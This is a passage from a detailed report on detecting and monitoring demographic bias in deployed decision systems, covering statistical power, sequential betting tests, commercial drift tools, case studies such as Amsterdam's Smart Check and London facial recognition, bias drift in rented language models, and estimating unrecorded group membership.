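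Because the formula squares $d$, detecting a 1-point gap requires about 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point gap, or a year of applications from group B. Even with unlimited applications from group A, the lender would need about 780 from group B to detect a 5-point gap. Testing for equal opportunity takes even longer, because it compares only applicants who would repay.

### Many comparisons and repeated looks

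A lender that compares five groups with a reference group on four measures makes 20 comparisons. If it tests each one every week at the 5% level, it runs 1,040 tests a year and should expect 52 false alarms if there are no real gaps. An analyst who took two days to investigate each would need 104 working days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 20 reduces false alarms to two or three a year. Dividing it by 1,040 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%, but each test then needs about three times as many cases to have the same chance of detecting a real gap. The lender also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

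Combining attributes such as sex and ethnicity makes both problems worse. A model can treat women well on average, and an ethnic minority well on average, while treating the women in that minority badly. To detect this, the lender has to look at each combination. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations, with an average of 250 applicants each month, and many would have far fewer. An ethnic group that makes up 2% of applicants might include 100 women, or 25 in each age band, and the table shows how little the lender could learn from 25 people in a month.

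Some tools report the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If all 40 combinations each had 250 applicants and the same chance of approval, luck alone would put the highest and lowest rates about 13 points apart in an average month, so a monitor with a 10-point limit would raise alarms almost constantly.

### A test that stays valid at every look

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that an operator can check after every decision without raising the false-alarm rate. Like the WATCH method described earlier, it uses an imaginary gambler, but she bets on differences between groups instead of prediction errors.

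She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each round she chooses a bet $\lambda$, then sees one decision from each group, counted as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Her wealth changes as follows:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(a_t - b_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the decisions for the applicants from groups A and B. As in WATCH, the alarm goes off when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so for 5% the limit is 20. These are the first five pairs with a constant bet of 0.2:

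| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If both groups have the same chance of approval, a pair that favours A is exactly as likely as one that favours B. She has to bet before she sees the pair, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever she bets, and her expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. If she stops playing as soon as she reaches 20, her expected wealth is at least 20 times her chance of getting there. That chance can therefore be at most 5%, however many pairs she sees. This result is called Ville's inequality. She tends to lose money when the groups are treated equally, since a win followed by a loss multiplies her wealth by 1.2 ×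 0.8 = 0.96.

With the lender's approval rates of 62% and 55%, only the group A applicant is approved in 27.9% of pairs, and only the group B applicant in 20.9%. The best constant bet is about 0.14, which would bring wealth to 20 after roughly 600 pairs, or nine days of group B's applications. The real test takes longer because nobody knows the best bet in advance. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

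This version ignores three-quarters of group A's applicants. If the gambler instead bet on how the average of four group A decisions compares with each group B decision, the 600 rounds would fall to about 380. To monitor 20 comparisons, the lender could run 20 separate games and raise each limit from 20 to 400, which would keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The wait would only double, because wealth grows exponentially.

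The size of the gap matters much more, since halving it makes the wait about four times as long. A lender may decide to tolerate small gaps. Chugg and colleagues handle this by subtracting the tolerated gap from each difference and playing two games, one for each direction. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender's 7-point gap would be about as hard to detect as a 2-point gap, and the wait would be at least 12 times as long.

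The guarantee holds through retraining and changes in the population, as long as the groups' approval rates are equal at every step. If a lasting gap opens later, the expected delay in detecting it is about the same as if monitoring had begun when the gap opened. A temporary gap may go undetected.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting-based test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. They used data on credit defaults, insurance and the US census. In a few cases, uncorrected permutation tests reacted faster than the betting test, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. A corrected version stayed within the false-alarm limit while conditions were stable, but was slower than the betting test. The experiments replayed existing datasets, so they show how the test behaves statistically but not how an organisation would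 respond to its alarms.

### Fixed windows in a commercial tool

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), raises an alert only if the whole confidence interval around the gap lies outside an allowed range. In the example in AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, Clarify computes the gap in favourable decisions every two days, and the allowed range is −10 to 10 points. Because a two-day batch may be small, Clarify resamples the data to calculate the confidence interval.

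At the lender's scale, a two-day window holds about 530 applications from group A and 130 from group B, so a 95% interval would extend about 9.4 points either side of the observed gap. The observed gap would have to exceed 19 points to trigger an alert. If the true gap were 15 points, only about 18% of windows would trigger one, though at least one alert within a month would be likely. For a group with 100 applicants a month, or about seven per window, the observed gap would have to be nearly 50 points.

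If the interval overlaps the allowed range, the true gap has not yet been shown to be unacceptable. AWS treats any overlap as a sign that the true gap is probably acceptable, but an observed gap of 18 points would have an interval from about 9 to 27, which overlaps the range slightly even though almost all of the interval lies outside it.

AWS's *Clarify availability change* announced that Clarify would close to new customers on 30 July 2026 and that AWS planned no new features for it. It tells customers to compute the bias measures themselves, since they are simple arithmetic. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests a replacement that sends an alert when a gap crosses a threshold, but doesn't mention an interval. If the lender treated everyone equally and used a 10-point threshold with two-day windows, it would get about six false alerts a year for group B. For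 the group with seven applicants per window, well over half the windows would produce a false alert. A customer who follows the new advice should add the interval back or use much longer windows.

### When the model changes during an audit

A thorough audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, examine what an auditor can still establish in that case. The owner supplies a random sample of the current model's decisions and describes the kind of model it may switch to, such as a neural network in place of a simpler one. The auditor then searches among models of the new kind for ones with the same demographic parity gap as the current model. A "weak" audit must find one, and a "strong" audit must find them all, so that the owner can choose between them.

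The sample needed for a weak audit grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the gap. It also grows with what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, after "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity. The SP dimension measures how many different patterns of group treatment the new kind of model can produce. For example, a straight line can divide three suitably placed applicants into approved and refused in eight ways. If two of them belong to one group and one to the other, only five of those ways count as different, because some only swap individuals within a group. The SP dimension is never larger than the corresponding measure of how hard a model is to learn, so an auditor can check the gap without learning to reproduce every decision.

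The samples can still be large. For a finite list of $|F|$ candidate models and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, Ajarra and Basu give a requirement of about

$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{8|F|}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 candidates, an error of 5 points and a failure rate of 5%, this comes to about 86,000 decisions, or more than eight months of the lender's applications. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit would probably need fewer.

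Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS data and on school pupils' results, replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the pupils. They write that the error is consistently below half a point, which doesn't match those figures.

An owner can use the method to find which replacements would leave the gap unchanged, but an unchanged gap may still be a bad one. The method also assumes that the sample represents the people the new model will be used on. If the applicants change along with the model, the lender has to measure the gap again. Ajarra and Basu leave continuous monitoring to future work.

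### Four possible responses

An operator with a reliable estimate of the gap still has to decide what to do. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among four responses: correct the system, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. If a large gap is based on very few people, the response is usually to collect more data. The amount of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

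They compared this rule with simpler ones in simulations, where they knew which gaps were real. Their penalty score weights missed bias more heavily than a false alarm.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Use only the confidence interval | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Combine the evidence | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

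The combined rule cut both kinds of error sharply, but the average cost fell by only 19%, probably because the rule often postpones a decision, which adds its own cost. The error rates also warrant some caution, because the same table gives a missed-bias rate of 0.46% for a rule that always intervenes, when that rate should be zero.

Fan and Wang then applied a calibrated version of the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. A rule based on the gap alone recommended correction in 32 of them. Of those 32, the new rule recommended correction in eight, data collection in 20 and monitoring in four. Nobody knows which action was right in these audits, so the results show only how much the recommendations change.

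The rule did worst where real bias was rare. In that setting, the calibrated version's loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best possible rule, compared with at most 2% higher in four other settings. It had become too cautious and triggered intervention too late. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may justify acting before the usual evidence has accumulated.

### When a correction makes the gap worse

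The case for waiting is stronger if the remedy can do harm. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common remedy that sets separate cut-offs for each group without changing the trained model. The study, called FAPE, covered 21 combinations of model and dataset in areas including criminal justice, lending, health and education.

The correction reduced the gap in favourable predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points. This suggests checking that a gap is substantial before trying to remove it, although both counts have caveats.

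Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. Narla measured the difference between the highest and lowest rates with no minimum group size, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the correction worked in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using records the model had not trained on. Five of the 14 cases used the same law-school data twice.

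The four cases at the low end are weak evidence. None compared people by race or sex; two compared types of business and two compared income bands. In one of the three that got worse, the gap rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

Narla's lending results give a better reason for care. One model originally predicted that borrowers in the lowest income quarter would default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio close to 1, but did so by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of this change came from a new rule for choosing cut-offs, introduced at the same time. Still, a lender monitoring only the ratio would have seen an improvement while refusing far more people.

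FAPE also includes a drift monitor, which uses the cumulative-sum method described earlier. Narla tested it on 30 simulated readings per model, in which the gap moved steadily 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged another five models after seven or eight readings of the shift, and never flagged the remaining seven. Real monthly gaps would vary by chance, especially in small groups, so the test gives little indication of how many false alarms the monitor would raise in use.

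### Ten false alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. After a false alert, officers may stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system scanned more than three million faces and gave 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the imbalance was "not statistically significant" and came from a very small sample, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it disturbing.

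Ten false alerts can show more than the force's answer implies. A 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance would be statistically significant if Black people made up less than 44% of those scanned. The BBC's report gives neither that share nor the force's calculation. The force deletes the biometric data of people who don't match the list, so it may have no direct count. It could estimate the share by having observers count passers-by at a sample of deployments. A significant result still would not identify the cause. If the list contained many Black suspects, Black passers-by might resemble someone on it more often, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

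A moderate disparity would be almost impossible to prove this way. Suppose Black people made up 20% of those scanned but 30% of false alerts, which would make their risk about 1.7 times everyone else's. The force would need about 137 false alerts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 14 years at ten a year. False alerts remain rare. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported 12 for the previous year, also from more than three million faces.

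None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But a single mistake can have much worse consequences. In February 2024 the cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson as a suspect. The local news site SW Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in court. The High Court has since found the force's policy compatible with human rights law, according to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

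### Waiting for certainty

Applying the same standard of proof to every group protects small groups less than large ones. With a test at the 5% level, the lender would usually notice within a month if a group of 2,000 were 4 points behind. But a group of 25 could be 20 points behind for months without setting off the alarm, even though its members might be the people the model harms most.

Lowering the standard for every response would bring back the weekly false alarms, and staff who learned to ignore alarms could miss a real one about a small group. It would also lead to unnecessary corrections, which can change decisions for everyone, as in Narla's lending results.

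Much of this conflict disappears if the standard of evidence depends on the response being considered. Acting makes sense when the probability of a real problem, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of acting. If an investigation costs $2,000 and the bias it might uncover would cost applicants $40,000, the lender should investigate once the probability of bias passes 5%, which requires far weaker evidence than a statistically significant test result. Retraining the model might cost $200,000 and create new errors, so it should require much stronger evidence.

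The easiest way to investigate a gap in a very small group is to read the cases. If the lender refused 45 of 100 applicants from a minority last month, a loan officer could review all 45 in a few days. The officer might find that the software misreads a foreign employer's payslips, which needs fixing whether or not the gap is statistically significant. The police could also review every false alert rather than a sample, since there are only 10 or 12 a year.

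Reading individual cases will not reveal a slight bias in the scores, since each refusal may look reasonable by itself. To detect one, the lender needs more data about the group. It could combine several months of data, but it would then notice changes later. A provider could combine results from many lenders that use the same model, though Bommasani and colleagues' hiring study shows that pooling can hide a gap at individual employers. The lender could also merge small groups into an "other" category, but this would be the worst choice if the model treated one of them badly and another well.

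## Does bias change after a system is released?

An operator that pools several months of data to measure a gap assumes that the gap stays the same throughout. In most of the systems researchers have followed over time, at least some gaps changed.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defined fairness drift as performance that changes differently over time in different subpopulations, and asked when it would justify pausing a tool. Direct evidence of it is still scarce. *KAISEN* (2026) applies the cumulative-sum chart to gaps between patient groups. It notes that most audits examine a model at a single point in time, and calls its own monitoring work an initial probe.

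A gap between groups can grow or shrink because different people start to apply, someone changes the model, or staff or applicants start to behave differently. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining a credit model won't help if the gap comes from loan officers who have started to override it for one group.

### Ten years of surgical patients

The longest record is in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used data from 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. The researchers trained three models on the 2013 cases, without race as an input, to estimate a patient's risk of death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men.

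Each model ran in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other was updated whenever a drift detector found that its predicted risks had become less accurate for patients as a whole. This happened twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. The updates rescaled everyone's predicted risks with one formula and did not retrain the model, so they are little evidence of what full retraining would do.

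| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
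| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable |

A model's overall decline in performance was a poor guide to changes in its fairness. The readmission model declined the most overall, but its gaps between Black and White patients held steady. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both groups, but faster for Black patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained.

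The last row of the table shows why the gap alone can mislead. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap between them narrowed. The updates corrected the calibration for men, and the gap returned. An analyst who watched only the gap would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse for men, and that the updates had set it back. Davis and colleagues suspect that the updates favoured men because men accounted for about ten in eleven cases, so updates fitted to all patients mostly corrected the model's errors for men.

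The models started out more accurate for women than for men, by between 9 and 12.5 percentage points in the 2013 test data. Women had fewer complications and fewer false alarms. But the pneumonia model's true positive rate, the share of patients with pneumonia it identified, was 18 points lower for women. The women's rate was uncertain because few of them developed pneumonia, though missed cases are probably the errors a surgeon would most want to monitor.

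The researchers built these models for the study, and no doctor acted on the scores. The drift in the unchanged versions must therefore have come from the patients, their care or the way hospitals recorded it. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, but the researchers did not establish which change affected which gap. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Davis and colleagues had too few patients of other races to follow them quarter by quarter.

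### Retraining on recent data

An operator that retrains its model has to decide how much old data to keep. The newest cases reflect current conditions best, but there are fewer of them, and they may include almost none from small groups.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared the options using four public American datasets on type 1 diabetes. The data covered 496 patients under 20 who wore continuous glucose monitors, with about 11,300 weekly observations. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, simulated successive updates, and measured gaps by sex, age, and the caregiver's income and education.

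Retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity, and made accuracy more erratic. Retraining on all earlier data kept the gaps smaller and steadier, but lowered accuracy on some datasets.

A random sample from all earlier batches, only as large as an average batch, worked about as well as the full history. This suggests the latest batch did badly because it covered too narrow a range of patients, and not just because it was small. Keeping a varied sample of old applications might therefore be an easy precaution for a lender.

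But the study simulated updates on stored data, and its groups were small. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 patients, so an average batch held only about 17 to 30, before any division by sex or income. The researchers also measured the absolute size of each gap, which is never negative, so chance can make gaps look larger than they are. *Time to Fake It* (2026) reports a similar problem in deepfake detection. It found that continual learning, in which a model trains on new data in stages, makes unfairness worse.

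### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could request flagged applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but being flagged did not mean an application was rejected. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real outcomes.

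The city had tried hard to avoid bias. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but left out gender, nationality and age. To spread needless investigations evenly across groups, it also decided in advance to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

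The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

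| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off, which is the kind of conflict Chouldechova's equation predicts when base rates differ. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias: they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

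To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the others. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and a high score. On the city's measure, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the city did not try to correct the bias against men, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew.

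The reweighted model then went live in a three-month pilot. It screened every incoming application, and its flags could lead to investigations. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists April to July.

The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city's main goal had been fewer investigations, with a higher share that found something wrong, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate barely changed from the caseworkers' level. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system.

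The cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which could explain the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The reweighting cannot be the whole cause, because the reweighted model had looked balanced on the earlier applications. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from the earlier ones. The investigators may also have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences, and the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged before, which may be relevant. Chance could also have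 contributed, since the pilot was short.

The city could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them entirely. If caseworkers had screened a random tenth of the applications, the city could have seen whether their error pattern had shifted too. The figures are also somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

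### The same language model a year later

Amsterdam controlled its own model, but many organisations rent one. A company that screens job applicants with a rented language model sends each application to a provider along with a model name, or identifier, and the provider decides what runs under that name.

For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each run covered 216 combinations, 25 times each.

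Only one of the four models in the first audit, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available a year later under the same identifier and by the same route. Both audits used identical prompts. The table gives some of the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average investments divided by the typical spread of investments. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| GPT-4.1's preference | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
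|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The overall pattern had changed in a joint test of nine such preferences ($p = 0.005$). Most of the larger changes over the year were several times as large as those over the five weeks from September to October 2026. But when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the unit of analysis, no single preference changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The evidence therefore supports a change in the overall pattern, but does not establish that GPT-4.1 became more or less biased towards any particular group. A joint test based on so few names can also produce false positives too often.

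The cause is unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but no document shows that this happened to GPT-4.1. Facchini's 2025 records also don't include the name of the model that answered each call.

Newer models still preferred founders from elite universities, though sometimes in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,400 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor had a 33-point gap in funding rates but a gap of only €9,400 in amounts. An audit that checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The successor also favoured women more strongly, with $d$ rising from 0.19 to 0.54.

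From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the standardised gap ($d$) rose from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros fell from about €24,100 to €19,700. The newer model's investments varied much less, so the smaller gap in euros was larger relative to the spread. An operator that tracks a standardised measure should therefore also record the raw gap.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that the bias persists across this whole class of models, but that evidence from an audit applies only to the model tested and goes out of date.

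The results are convincing for the university preference, but a university isn't a protected attribute, and investors might defend the preference on economic grounds. Those for origin are weaker, because each combination of origin and gender had only three names, and nobody checked how people perceive them. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Three of the four comparisons between old and new models span a full year, so they mix the effect of the new model with any other changes during that year.

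Some models' results changed within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the university gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled from about €36,700, under the same identifier and settings. Facchini repeated the run only once, so the increase could be a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

### A hospital warning system with few harmful gaps

Not every deployed system develops a serious bias. CHARTwatch, an early-warning model at a large academic hospital, predicts which patients on general medicine wards will die or need intensive care. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) compared care and outcomes before the hospital introduced the model with those from late 2020 to mid-2022, when it was in use.

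The model caught a broadly similar share of deteriorating patients whatever their age, sex, housing status or neighbourhood. It gave more false alarms for the oldest patients, but the researchers found no meaningful difference between the other groups. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but the changes within individual groups were too uncertain to show a benefit or harm to any one group.

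By contrast, *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd et al., 2023) found that another warning system's bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

The largest change at the CHARTwatch hospital was in what staff did. High-risk alerts came with a standard procedure, which included reassessing the patient and discussing the goals of care. Among homeless patients, the share with a new order recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while the share among other patients did not change significantly. A monitor that tracked only the model's predictions would have missed this change. The procedure may have corrected an earlier neglect, since homeless patients had fewer of these orders before, but a count of orders doesn't show whether the conversations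 were good.

These results are reassuring, but the study has some limits. The hospital lacked reliable data on race and language, so the researchers used the make-up of patients' neighbourhoods instead. There were too few deaths to examine combinations of groups, and other changes between the two periods could have affected care. The study also treated the whole period of use as one block, so it could have missed a gap that opened and closed within that time.

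### Telling the causes apart

An operator can often separate the three causes by holding some factors fixed. Suppose the lender updates its model and the gap in approval rates grows from 7 to 12 percentage points. Before the update, loan officers had accepted every recommendation.

| Applications | Model | Officers' changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | None | 7 points |
| Old | New | None | 9 points |
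| New | New | None | 10 points |
| New | New | Included | 12 points |

The new model accounts for 2 points, the change in applicants for 1 and the officers for 2. The exact split can depend on the order of the steps, but the lender can use it to decide where to look. This calculation requires the full log described earlier and a working copy of the model.

Some of the studies above used part of this method. Davis and colleagues ran an unchanged model alongside an updated one on the same patients, which isolates the effect of the updates. Facchini used the same invented applicants throughout, so any change in the results had to come from the provider's side or from chance.

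Changes in behaviour are the hardest to isolate. If applicants in one group learn to keep their accounts busy, as the Kenyan bank's customers did, this will appear in the calculation as a change in applicants. Interviews or a sudden cluster of similar values might reveal it. When staff supply the outcome labels, a shift in their judgement looks like a change in the model's errors. Amsterdam could have tested for this by giving its 2023 investigators a sample of the 2021–22 files, mixed with new ones, and comparing their conclusions with the earlier findings.

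### How long a single audit remains informative

This evidence does not support a single expiry date for all bias audits. In the study of veterans, most calibration gaps between Black and White patients showed no trend over ten years, even when the models were not updated, so an early audit of calibration would have remained a fair guide for a long time. An audit of the accuracy gap between women and men in the same models would have become steadily less reliable. The results of Smart Check's bias test stopped holding as soon as the city used the model on live cases.

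When a customer rents a model, the provider may abruptly make an audit useless by replacing the model. Facchini audited Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026. On 8 October, 24 days later, Google began redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in a changelog, but the old name still worked, so a customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept relying on an audit of a model it no longer used. OpenAI and Mistral each promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but they gave only three months' notice for the models in the study.

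An audit can be a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size, as with the university preference. But the direction can also reverse, as it did with Smart Check. The system's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the earlier finding that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

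Facchini recommends that organisations record which model answered each request and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a replacement or redirect. One run of 5,400 calls to Claude took about an hour. Repeating the same invented cases can reveal a change in the model, but the operator needs recent real cases to find a gap caused by new applicants or by its own staff.

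## How can bias be monitored when group membership is not recorded?

The lender in the example knows which group each applicant belongs to, but outside mortgage lending, most American lenders don't. An operator without this information can ask people, look them up in another organisation's records, or estimate their group from their names and addresses. It can also calculate how large the gap between groups could be, or get totals from a third party that keeps individual answers hidden. US regulators and researchers have relied heavily on estimates of group membership, and a crude estimate can make a 10-point gap look like 46 points.

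### Why the information is missing

In the United States, a lender may not normally collect an applicant's race for a credit card, car loan or student loan. This makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also makes discrimination harder for compliance staff and regulators to detect, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) point out in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Mortgages are an exception because a separate law provides for collecting the data.

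In healthcare, the obstacles are more often cost and trust. Kallus and colleagues report that health plans and hospitals lack race data on most of their members and patients, partly because people fear discrimination if they answer. Sometimes another organization holds the data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, doesn't ask about race. The Census Bureau does, but legal and institutional barriers limit who can link the two agencies' records.

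Sex and age are usually easier to find out. The IRS can get both from Social Security records, and a lender often needs a date of birth to check someone's identity. Disability is the hardest because it covers many conditions, can begin or end at any time, and is almost impossible to infer from a name or address. A lender may also have less legal reason to ask about it, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists age but not disability as a protected characteristic, though the Fair Housing Act does list disability.

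### Asking people and linking records

Despite the ban on asking about race, US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, if the answer is used only to check compliance and cannot affect the decision (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). This gives the most direct information about how people see themselves, but many people don't answer. In the pymetrics hiring data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

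Missing answers shrink the sample and can also bias it, because people with weak credit histories might well be more reluctant to answer. Suppose half of group B's 2,000 applicants answer, and the lender approves 60% of them but only 50% of those who don't. Group B's true approval rate is 55%, but the lender sees 60%. If group A's answers are representative, the 7-point gap appears to be 2 points.

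An organization can avoid asking people for their group membership again by linking its records to a dataset that already includes it. Researchers studying tax audits matched taxpayers in North Carolina with the state's public voter register, which records race for most voters. They found a unique match on name and address for 47% of taxpayers, or about 2.5 million people. Anyone who had recently moved, couldn't vote or shared a name with someone at the same address might be missing from the matched group. A lender using this method could adjust for differences in age or income between the people it matched and the rest, but not for differences it hadn't recorded. Most states' voter registers don't record race.

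### Estimating group membership from a name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines two clues from census data: how common a surname is in each group, and how many members of each group live in a neighbourhood. With $s$ for the surname and $g$ for the neighbourhood, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(B \mid s,g) = \frac{P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B)}{P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B) + P(A \mid s)\,P(g \mid A)}$$

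Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.04% of all members of group B and 0.01% of all members of group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.0004}{0.40 \times 0.0004 + 0.60 \times 0.0001} = \frac{0.00016}{0.00022} \approx 73\%$$

Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to belong to group A. But members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in this neighbourhood, so the surname and address together make group B more likely.

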